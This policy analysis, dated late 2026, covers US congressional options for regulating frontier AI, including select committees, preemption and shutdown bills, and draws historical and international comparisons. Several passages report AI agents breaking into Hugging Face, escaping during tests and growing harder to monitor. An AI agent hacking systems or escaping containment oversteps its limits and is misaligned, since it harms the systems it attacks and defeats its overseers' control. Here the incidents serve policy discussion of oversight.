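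The House is having the same dispute. In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a select committee, but in November some incoming chairs lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. The House will settle this in the rules package it adopts when the new Congress meets in January.

Schumer won the leadership vote 38 to 12 on December 1, according to WPXI's *The Latest*. He has not taken a side. Before the vote, his spokeswoman said he was developing an AI agenda with the incoming committee heads, which suggests he may prefer to work through them. On December 4, AP reported that lawmakers still hadn't decided.

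Cruz has a stake in the answer, but he has a point. A select committee that can only hold hearings doesn't remove any obstacle to a bill. In 2007 the House created one on global warming and gave it no power to send bills to the floor. The climate bill that passed the House two years later still had to go through the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Senate never voted on it.

A select committee with more power can work much faster. In June 2002, the House set one up to assemble the bill creating the Department of Homeland Security. The standing committees sent it their recommendations by a July deadline, the House passed the bill that month, and it became law in November. An AI bill would almost certainly take longer, because the president wanted that department and the work began less than a year after the September 11 attacks. But the method suits an agency whose work crosses many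 jurisdictions. If Congress wants a regulator, it should give any select committee a deadline and the power to write the final bill, although incoming chairs would probably fight that version even harder.

People also disagree about whether the work should be public. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that the secrecy of Schumer's 2023 forums contributed to the failure of the bills that followed, because neither the press nor the public understood why the bills were needed. Schumer blamed the failure on Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and both explanations may be right.

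### Preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. A federal law that preempts all state rules on a subject acts as a ceiling, since no state can go further. One that preempts only weaker state rules acts as a floor.

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal law ready to replace them. At a hearing, Lori Trahan called it an "unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry" (Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*). Obernolte said he would love the ban to last "months, not years" but wanted it to give everyone a reason to negotiate. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senior Republicans, including Cruz and House majority leader Steve Scalise, pushed for preemption, but Congress repeatedly rejected it, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

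By January 2026, Ted Lieu was using state laws to put pressure on the White House and technology companies. He told Axios that he was asking them whether they wanted regulation from 17 states or from Congress (*Inside Democrats' AI division*, 2026).

On June 4, Trahan, Obernolte and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have displaced a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data and part of another on watermarking. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois,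 with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal standards. The draft itself did not distinguish between "federalizing" a state law and preempting it.

Trahan's position had changed considerably in a year, though this time companies would have had federal duties in return. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry and labour groups also opposed the draft. It still called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action.

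Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, the bill that followed the draft, would preempt only state laws that are less strict. If the federal law required a developer to report an incident within 72 hours, it would override a state deadline of 15 days but not one of 24 hours. Whole laws are harder to compare, because a state might have stricter audit rules but weaker reporting rules than the federal government. Congress should therefore specify that courts compare each requirement separately.

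States support a federal law but don't want to give up their own. In September, attorneys general from about two dozen states asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation", according to Formosa Deportiva's *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, while they continued to pursue AI companies under state law. On November 22, the National Governors Association reached a bipartisan position that the federal government should oversee national and international risks and states should govern the use of AI in areas they already regulate (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). This resembles the June draft's division between development and use, so the governors may be easier to satisfy than Trahan's critics.

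Developers want one set of rules. A company trains a model once for the whole country, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for everyone. Developers reasonably ask why California should set the rules for Texas. A federal minimum standard would not solve this problem, because any state could still set stricter rules.

The White House also wants states out of AI development, but its March framework offers Democrats no new regulator in return.

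Preemption is probably the most valuable thing Democrats can offer in exchange for a regulator. Trahan's floor is better protection if Congress doesn't revisit the law for years, but it gives Republicans and developers less reason to support the bill. Trahan may have to proceed without Obernolte. A possible compromise would preempt state rules only on subjects the federal law covers, and only once the new regulator's rules are in force. If preemption began when the president signed the law, companies could go years without state or federal rules on those subjects.

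### What followed the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face is a test of whether incidents lead to laws. Lawmakers introduced two major House bills within days. A larger set of proposals followed in September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned that laboratories were building systems they wouldn't be able to control.

| Bill | When it appeared | What had become of it by early December |
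|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | July, within days of the disclosure | Congress hasn't passed it, but some lawmakers still want a shutdown requirement |
| FRONTIER Act | July 23, after the June draft | Trahan is rewriting it without Obernolte's agreement |
| Klobuchar's bill on catastrophic risks | Under discussion in September | Cruz, who had hoped to make progress on it, was speaking in November of finding "common ground" in the next Congress |
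| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Late September | Sanders is still campaigning for it, and Congress hasn't passed it |

The breach clearly prompted the kill switch bill, whose announcement Baeza Garcia (2026) covered in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The FRONTIER Act would probably have appeared anyway, since its draft was published six weeks before the breach, but the breach affected the debate over what the act should include. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought new language on containing models and a committee vote in September.

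In mid-September, seven Democrats and three Republicans wrote to House leaders asking them to take up AI legislation "immediately". They argued that Congress couldn't rely on companies to choose which incidents to report, since OpenAI hadn't known about its own agents' attack for about a week. The House was about to begin a recess that would last through the midterms. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that the House left a day early because Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled the last day of votes.

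A few days earlier, Johnson had said Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Trump called the fears about AI a "hoax". An incident can prompt ten members of Congress to write a letter, but the Speaker still decides whether to schedule a vote.

Coxon's warning may have done more than the breach to get lawmakers' attention. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, said it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. But the effects of the warning and the breach are hard to separate, because lawmakers were still learning what OpenAI's agents had done when the warning came.

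The breach happened less than five months ago, so it is too early to conclude that it won't lead to a law. The 2008 financial crisis led Congress to create the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau almost two years later. But the current Congress ends on January 3, and every bill it hasn't passed expires then. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and start over in committee.

### Public opinion, lobbying and the veto

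The new majority has public concern about AI behind it. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast".

Neither result shows that the public wants a licensing agency. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about electricity prices might have no opinion on testing models. The AP-NORC result doesn't show what people would give up for slower development. The polls give Congress good reason to act, but they don't help much in choosing between the bills.

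Advocates for regulation are organising in response to these results, but their demands differ. After the election, more than 50 groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to keep technology industry allies from chairing key committees. According to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, the groups wanted chairs who would support binding rules, protect stronger state laws and refuse money from the industry's political action committees. A new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier development. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for less: mandatory incident reports, liability rules and a government power to stop catastrophically risky models.

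Technology companies can spend far more. OpenAI, Anthropic and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have put millions of dollars into new lobbying operations. The industry doesn't have a single position either. Anthropic has circulated its own bill to regulate frontier developers, though even a company that sincerely wants regulation may lobby for the version that suits it best.

Trump is the largest obstacle to a new regulator. He has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, and his June executive order ruled out basing mandatory licensing on its testing framework. But he has also spoken in favour of kill switches. After Schumer was elected leader, Trump mentioned his veto and added that "we want to make deals too", though he was talking about health care and other subjects rather than AI in particular.

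Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers child safety, electricity costs and intellectual property. That could produce a bill Trump would sign, but it wouldn't create a regulator for frontier AI unless he dropped his opposition to new rulemaking bodies. Over the next two years, a narrower deal on incident reporting and shutdown controls seems more likely than licensing.

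Committees can start investigating in January without waiting for that deal. They can subpoena a developer's incident records without the support of four Republican senators or the president's signature. They can't order the company to change anything, but the records would help Congress decide what a regulator needs to know.

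## What earlier technologies show about starting without a regulator

If an agency already had the power to regulate frontier AI, new rules wouldn't need the votes of four Republican senators. But that agency might have used its power badly, or spent years defending it against other agencies. Governments have faced the same problem with gene splicing, test-tube babies, financial derivatives and atomic energy.

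### Two arguments that predict different things

The argument for starting without a regulator is based on how established agencies behave. An old agency has rules to defend, jurisdiction it doesn't want to share, and companies it has learned to get along with. It may also issue weak guidelines that satisfy the public's demand for action and so prevent a law. If agencies usually behave like this, the historical record should show them opposing new binding rules. Rules should also have come sooner, or been stronger, where there was no agency to object.

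The opposing argument is that without a regulator, no official has a duty to start making rules. There may also be no reliable information about the technology, nobody who can draft a workable law, and nobody with the standing to get it passed. If so, the history of earlier technologies should include warnings that no official had to answer, and bills that were badly written or had no influential supporter.

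The delay between an expert warning and the first rule that binds everyone is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a rough guide at best, since a bad rule can also come quickly.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. In 1973, scientists at a Gordon Conference, a research meeting, voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. They worried that somebody might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into an infectious one. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), an academy panel then called for a pause in certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on safety precautions for the rest.

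The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the precautions into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound researchers who took NIH money, and other federal agencies imposed them on their own grant holders. A company spending its own money could legally ignore them, though most industries chose to comply.

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, chaired a committee of federal agencies that looked for an existing law to cover the companies too. Its lawyers studied four statutes in detail, including the disease-control law that the government later used for its pandemic eviction ban. Fredrickson (1977), in *Summary Statement*, told a Senate subcommittee that no statute or combination of statutes would clearly cover all the work. The committee therefore asked for a new law to license laboratories and register projects. In June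 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department stretched existing export controls to cover Anthropic's models.

Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that Congress would pass a law, with only its scope and strictness left to settle. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills and four committees held extensive hearings, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber.

Drafting a law was not the main obstacle. Fredrickson's committee settled the elements of one by mid-March 1977, and Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a bill based on them on April 1. Drafting went less smoothly in the House. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, a senior member asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a bill, but congressional staff found procedural errors in it, so a colleague wrote another. The two chambers also disagreed about preemption. The House bill would have overridden stricter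 local rules, which Kennedy wanted to protect. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, had already passed a binding ordinance in February 1977. Time's *Doomsday* reported that its standards were only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

The scientists' opposition probably mattered more. At the June 1977 Gordon Conference, 137 people signed a letter against Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to the regulation. Some of those who had raised the alarm now thought they had exaggerated the danger. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, regrets that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines had consulted too few experts on infection, who understood how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was to cause an epidemic. He recalls that legislators' enthusiasm for a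 law declined steadily through 1977 and 1978.

The NIH was also slow to respond to new evidence. Its guidelines needed revising within six months, but they included no procedure for changing them, and a new version took effect only in January 1979. Once the NIH had a procedure, it loosened the rules three times by July 1981. The last change exempted work with the laboratory strain used in about 80 percent of studies.

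Britain is the best available comparison because its scientists heard the same warning at the same time and it had a regulator. The newly created Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforced a 1974 act requiring every employer to protect workers and the public as far as was reasonably practicable. An advisory group issued guidance on laboratory safety, and regulations under the act required laboratories to report genetic manipulation work to HSE and the group. Taylor explains in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms* that inspectors could then use the guidance as the standard for judging whether a laboratory was meeting its general duty under the act.

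These regulations came into force on August 1, 1978, about five years after the Gordon Conference vote. When an MP asked why they had taken so long, a minister blamed "extensive consultation" (Hansard, 1978). The regulations covered making a modified organism but not its later use, which HSE brought under specific regulations only in 1989. Taylor worked for HSE and thinks highly of its record. Even allowing for that, Britain had a rule that bound private companies and the United States didn't. HSE could write the British rule without a new act of Parliament.

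### Human fertilisation in Britain

Britain had no regulator for in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, when the first IVF baby was born there in 1978. In 1982 the government appointed a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its report of July 1984 recommended creating a statutory body to license fertility treatment and embryo research, and banning research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. The main scientific and medical bodies welcomed the report, while the Catholic Church, anti-abortion groups and many politicians opposed it. The two sides disagreed about when human life deserves protection, a question that experiments could not settle.

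The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority without waiting for Parliament. It inspected clinics and issued licences, although it was legal to work without a licence. Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* describes this through a talk by Peter Braude, one of the scientists whose research was at stake.

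In February 1985, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to advance a bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research and required a minister's authority to fertilise an egg outside the body. Opponents made long speeches until the bill ran out of time. If they had failed, Britain could have had a binding rule within about a year of the Warnock report, which would look like a success if judged only by how long it took.

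The government moved much more slowly. It held a consultation in December 1986, in which 70 percent of responses supported a statutory authority of the kind Warnock had proposed, and set out its plans in a White Paper in 1987. Its own bill contained alternative versions of the clause on embryo research, and most members could vote as they liked. Parliament chose to allow the research under licence. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990, and a new authority opened in 1991. Breaches could bring up to ten years in prison, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*.

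The delay probably produced a better law, at least for those who wanted research regulated rather than banned. By then, Parliament had years of voluntary licensing to learn from, scientists had organised to brief MPs, and doctors in London had just announced success in screening embryos for genetic disease. Cave (2023) notes in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)* that the authority has also survived several proposals to abolish or merge it.

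Voluntary licensing did not reduce the demand for a law, though critics of voluntary schemes might have expected it to. One reason is that the Warnock report had already described the statutory body that should replace it. Another is that researchers had seen Parliament come close to banning their work, so they had good reason to prefer licensing to a ban. American biologists in 1977, by contrast, saw the proposed law itself as the threat.

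### Over-the-counter derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as corn, a currency or an interest rate. Some derivatives trade on public exchanges, while others, called over-the-counter derivatives, are private deals. In 1974 Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and gave it authority, with some exceptions, over all derivatives trading. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, describes how a private market grew up outside that authority in the 1980s. The CFTC left it alone and later formally exempted much of it. Banking regulators took a relaxed view, and securities firms moved the business into affiliates over which their own regulator had little authority. Several agencies had some claim to authority over the market, but none oversaw all of it.

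GAO, the government's own auditor, gave an early warning in *Financial Derivatives* (1994), which urged Congress to require federal regulation of every major derivatives dealer. Fifteen closely linked dealers handled most of the American trade, so GAO thought the government would probably have to step in during a severe crisis.

Six securities firms formed a policy group instead, and in March 1995 they published a voluntary framework under which dealers would estimate their risks with their own models and share the results with regulators. GAO later closed its recommendation even though Congress had not acted, noting that, in the absence of a market catastrophe, the group's work "has replaced the urgency for congressional action". GAO had also asked regulators to build a central record of which dealers were exposed to whom. The regulators replied that they shared information informally and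 that a central record would be unnecessarily expensive.

On May 7, 1998, the CFTC, then led by Brooksley Born, asked the public whether it should change its approach to over-the-counter derivatives. Its *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) covered registration, capital, record-keeping and other matters. The agency said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and promised that any new restriction would apply only to future deals. The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said they had "grave concerns" and questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction. POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* draws on government records of an April 1998 meeting about the issue.

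They had a serious legal point. Futures contracts generally had to trade on an exchange, so a court might refuse to enforce the private contracts if they counted as futures. Even asking whether they did could unsettle a market already worth trillions of dollars on paper. But Congress could have removed this doubt and still kept some oversight. In July 1998, Born warned the House that a pending bill would stop her agency from acting even in an emergency (*Testimony Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, 1998).

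In October, a few weeks after the large hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, Congress barred the CFTC from writing new rules on these contracts for about six months. Born left in 1999. That November the four agencies, including the CFTC under a new chairman, jointly recommended that Congress exclude most of the market from the law, which it did in December 2000.

In September 2008, the government rescued AIG, an insurer that had used derivatives to guarantee other firms against losses on mortgage investments. *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (Stout, 2011) puts most of the blame for the crisis on the 2000 law, but acknowledges that experts still debate the cause. Falling house prices and reckless lending would have done great damage anyway. In July 2010, Gary Gensler, by then chairman of the CFTC, described the bill before Congress as the first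 comprehensive regulation of the market (*Statement of Gary Gensler*, 2010). The bill became law three weeks later as part of the Dodd-Frank Act.

Both sides can cite this case. Three established agencies fought to keep a fourth from regulating areas they considered theirs, and voluntary action reduced the pressure on Congress. But the official who raised the alarm also worked for an established agency, and she could raise it formally because her agency had a statute and a procedure for doing so. The worst feature of the arrangement was that no agency had a duty to write a rule, though several could object to one.

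### Atomic energy

Congress acted fastest on atomic energy. In June 1945, scientists on the wartime bomb project warned in the Franck Report that the United States could not keep its nuclear monopoly and that uncontrolled weapons would lead to an arms race. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, less than 14 months later, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the atomic program from the Army the following January.

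The War Department backed an atomic energy bill that would have given military officers a large role and punished breaches of secrecy severely. Many Manhattan Project scientists lobbied against it. The Senate set up a special committee under Brien McMahon, which wrote a bill for a civilian commission. Congress passed that bill as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, with some concessions to the military. This is a good precedent for giving a select committee on AI the power to write legislation.

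But Congress had unusual advantages. The government already owned the factories, the materials and the secrets, and it paid most of the experts. No private industry stood to lose money, and the 1946 Act prevented one from forming by giving the government ownership of nearly all the material that could fuel a reactor or a bomb.

In 1954, Congress let companies build and own nuclear reactors, which meant the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage the industry and protect the public from it. In June 1956, the commission's own committee of reactor experts said there was not enough information to be sure that Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, would be safe. The commission granted a construction permit in August and kept the committee's letter from the public. The FDA also went against its advisers' judgement when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, but the public could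 read what those advisers had concluded.

Congress responded in 1957 by writing the safety committee into law and requiring it to publish its reports. Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. In hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's own specialists testified that its standards for emergency cooling were inadequate. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to another agency. Separating the two jobs had taken 20 years. Any proposal for the Commerce Department to regulate AI while promoting American AI companies should include a way to avoid the same conflict.

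### How the two arguments fare

| Case | Who already had a role | Expert warning | First rule that bound everyone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US | NIH, as a funder | Mid-1973 | None. NIH's terms bound its grant holders from June 1976 | No general federal law followed |
| Recombinant DNA, Britain | HSE, as a regulator | Mid-1973 | August 1978 | About 5 years |
| Human fertilisation, Britain | No regulator | July 1984 | November 1990 | 6 years 4 months |
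| Over-the-counter derivatives, US | Several regulators with partial claims | May 1994 | July 2010 | 16 years 2 months |
| Atomic energy, US | The Army, as owner and developer | June 1945 | August 1946 | About 14 months |

The length of each delay depends on the starting point chosen. The delay was 12 years for both derivatives, counting from Born's question in 1998, and human fertilisation, counting from the first IVF birth.

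The table gives limited support for starting without a regulator. The longest delay came where several regulators already had a claim and the shortest where none did, but other factors explain much of this difference. Atomic energy had no industry to resist regulation, and the government owned everything. HSE is also a counterexample, since it was the established regulator and produced a binding rule when American legislators couldn't.

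Poor drafting explains very little of what went wrong in these cases. American officials produced a workable outline for regulating recombinant DNA within weeks, but Congress considered it for two years without passing it. Lack of information did more damage, particularly in derivatives, where regulators turned down a record that would have shown who was exposed to whom. The biggest advantage any established regulator had was the power of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to write a rule under an act Parliament had already passed.

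What the people facing regulation expect to happen without a law seems to matter at least as much, though it is missing from both arguments. British embryo researchers feared a ban, so they supported licensing. American biologists and derivatives dealers were comfortable with the status quo and lobbied to keep it. AI developers are somewhere in between. Without a federal statute, they face a growing number of state laws and the possibility of another letter from the Commerce Department.

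### Regulatory capture

Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* defines regulatory capture as any case in which special interests shape what the state does to serve private goals, so it can happen outside regulatory agencies too. It can work through money and jobs, or through culture, when regulators come to see people in the industry as colleagues or defer to their status. In information capture, companies overwhelm officials with complex material or show them only favorable evidence. Capture is strong if the result is worse than having no regulation, and weak if regulation still helps but falls well short of what it could achieve.

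These distinctions are useful because it is easy to apply the word "captured" to any decision that pleases an industry. Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* repeats a report that Lawrence Summers, then a senior Treasury official, told Born by telephone that he had 13 bankers in his office predicting a financial crisis if she went ahead. If the report is accurate, the banks had excellent access to the Treasury, but that doesn't prove they changed anyone's mind. Rubin and Greenspan may have sincerely believed that the market could regulate itself. There is better evidence for information capture, because under the 1995 framework regulators learned about the dealers' risks from the dealers' own models.

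The Atomic Energy Commission's problem had a different cause. It favoured the nuclear industry partly because Congress had told it to develop that industry. Tougher leaders would have had the same duty, so Congress had to split the agency.

The NIH case shows that rules written by insiders are not always weak. The 1976 guidelines, which scientists wrote for other scientists, turned out to be too strict. Insiders had a strong influence later, when they opposed Kennedy's bill, but by then the evidence increasingly supported them. An observer in 1977 would have found it very hard to tell whether the biologists had learned something or were just tired of the rules.

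Starting without a regulator removes one target for capture, but industry can still influence the legislature. Congress itself passed the derivatives exemption. Von Knebel also cites the US telecommunications law of 1996, which companies spent more than $50 million lobbying to shape. Governments can, however, build protections against capture into a new agency from the start. Britain's 1990 Act barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the fertilisation authority and limited them to fewer than half of its other members. That would be harder to copy for frontier AI because so many of the qualified people have worked for a developer.

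### What the comparison can bear

Four cases can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. If having a regulator made no difference, so that each case was equally likely to favour either argument, all four would still agree one time in eight, and these four don't agree. They are also famous cases, remembered because something dramatic happened or because the new agency lasted. People rarely write histories of technologies that an established regulator absorbed with little trouble, so a list like this probably makes established regulators look worse than they are.

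Congress failed to pass a law on recombinant DNA and failed to regulate derivatives, but in hindsight only the second failure looks like a disaster, mainly because the biologists' original fears were exaggerated and Brooksley Born's fears about derivatives were not. Legislators in 1977 and 1998 couldn't know which fears were exaggerated, and legislators deciding about AI in 2027 can't know either.

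Frontier AI is also moving much faster. The NIH's guidelines barely changed for two and a half years, which frustrated biologists but was tolerable. Six years and four months passed between the Warnock report and the 1990 Act. Voluntary licensing could fill that gap for IVF because clinics in 1990 were still doing recognisably the same thing as in 1984. For AI, a gap of the same length ending in December 2026 would have begun in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.

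AI developers are more secretive than the biologists were. The scientists of 1973 announced their worries, paused their own experiments and argued about the risks largely in the open, although *Germ Line Gene Editing* recounts Kennedy's complaint that the Asilomar participants "were making public policy" in private. Atomic research was far more secret, but the government held the secrets, while in AI, as in derivatives, private firms hold them. For example, OpenAI knew more about the Hugging Face attack than any official did until it chose to let investigators in.

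Most recombinant DNA researchers depended on federal grants, so the NIH could bind them without a statute. Frontier AI developers raise their money from investors and customers. The nearest equivalent would be to attach safety conditions to government contracts, which the executive branch could do quickly, but a developer could turn the contracts down. Unlike the derivatives regulators of 1998, who would have had to ask the dealers for information, the federal government now has its own testers, though they depend on developers' cooperation.

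## How China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and US states compare

Gene splicing and derivatives differ so much that it is hard to tell how far institutions explain what happened to each. ChatGPT allows a closer comparison. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, and within a few months governments with very different institutions were worrying about the same kind of system.

| Government | Relevant body in November 2022 | Binding rule | In effect | Months after ChatGPT |
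|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | An internet regulator | Interim measures on generative AI | August 15, 2023 | 8.5 |
| European Union | No AI regulator, but an AI law under negotiation | AI Act duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | 32 |
| European Union | As above | Power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | 44 |
| California | No AI regulator | SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 37 |
| New York | No AI regulator | RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 49 |
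| United Kingdom | Sector regulators | None for frontier developers | No date | 48 so far |

### China's internet regulator

China came closest to having an established regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices online content, and it was already writing rules for algorithms. Since March 2022, it had required companies to file details of any recommendation systems that could sway public opinion. On November 25, 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, the CAC finished rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated images, voices and text.

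In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules on generative AI for a month of public comment. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no company training on the open web could do. The final version, which the CAC issued with six other agencies in July, requires companies to take effective steps to improve their data. It also exempts systems not offered to the public in China. The agencies relied on existing cybersecurity and data laws, so no legislature had to vote on the rules.

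Under the measures, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. In practice, this means the service needs approval before release. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public on August 31, 2023, after getting permission. According to a technical guide from February 2024, the assessment requires a developer to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it isn't supposed to answer.

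The CAC does enforce its rules. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, and in June 2025 the agency said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign against misuse.

China's speed is good evidence for the value of having an existing regulator, but the rule reflects that regulator's purpose. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controls information, so it treated chatbots mainly as a new source of information, and it requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values". The technical guide tells developers to pay attention to biological weapons and to AI that copies itself, but its numerical tests assess what the model says, so a model that is very good at hacking could pass if it answers political questions correctly.

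### The European Union built its regulator along with its law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI by use. It placed heavy duties on systems for uses such as screening job applicants, but had no specific rules for models without a particular use. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the European Parliament added general-purpose AI in June 2023, and how negotiators later created a stricter tier for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, before the Act entered into force that August.

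Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

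These duties applied from August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't penalize violations for the first year. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model and order safety measures, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico. If the Commission has serious grounds to suspect a systemic risk, it can restrict the model or take it off the EU market. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million.

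The AI Office seems understaffed for those powers. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it has 145 people in six teams, with 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. According to tportal, the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. During that time it was preparing rules for an industry that pays far better than the EU does. Its present head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy, but had not previously worked directly on AI safety.

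### What Brussels has enforced so far

The AI Office began by asking questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, and he describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. (A legal summary, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives the date as August 29.)

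One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation of models, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Many companies seem to have ignored the duty to publish a summary in its first year, when no one could fine them. Some may have had until 2027 to comply, if their models were old enough to qualify for the later deadline.

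The Hugging Face attack came about three weeks before the EU's enforcement powers took effect. At the end of July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the summer's incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Australia, which had no comparable rule, did not learn of the Medicare portal incident until September. The EU AI Act's reporting duty probably helped, though both companies also had reason to stay on good terms with an office that would soon be able to fine them.

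In October the Commission formally asked both companies about the incidents, and in November it asked for more detail. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says that formal proceedings are planned but could slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was reading the replies. It has not yet opened a formal case against either company or imposed a fine.

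The Act may also not cover what happened. The agents escaped during a test, and the law generally exempts testing before a model's release, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarising a New York Times investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting round the exemption by treating the escape as a failure of the company's risk assessment. That argument would be easier to make about any model in the attack that OpenAI had already put on the EU market. For an unreleased model, the exemption looks like a serious obstacle, and the Commission would do well to ask legislators to narrow it.

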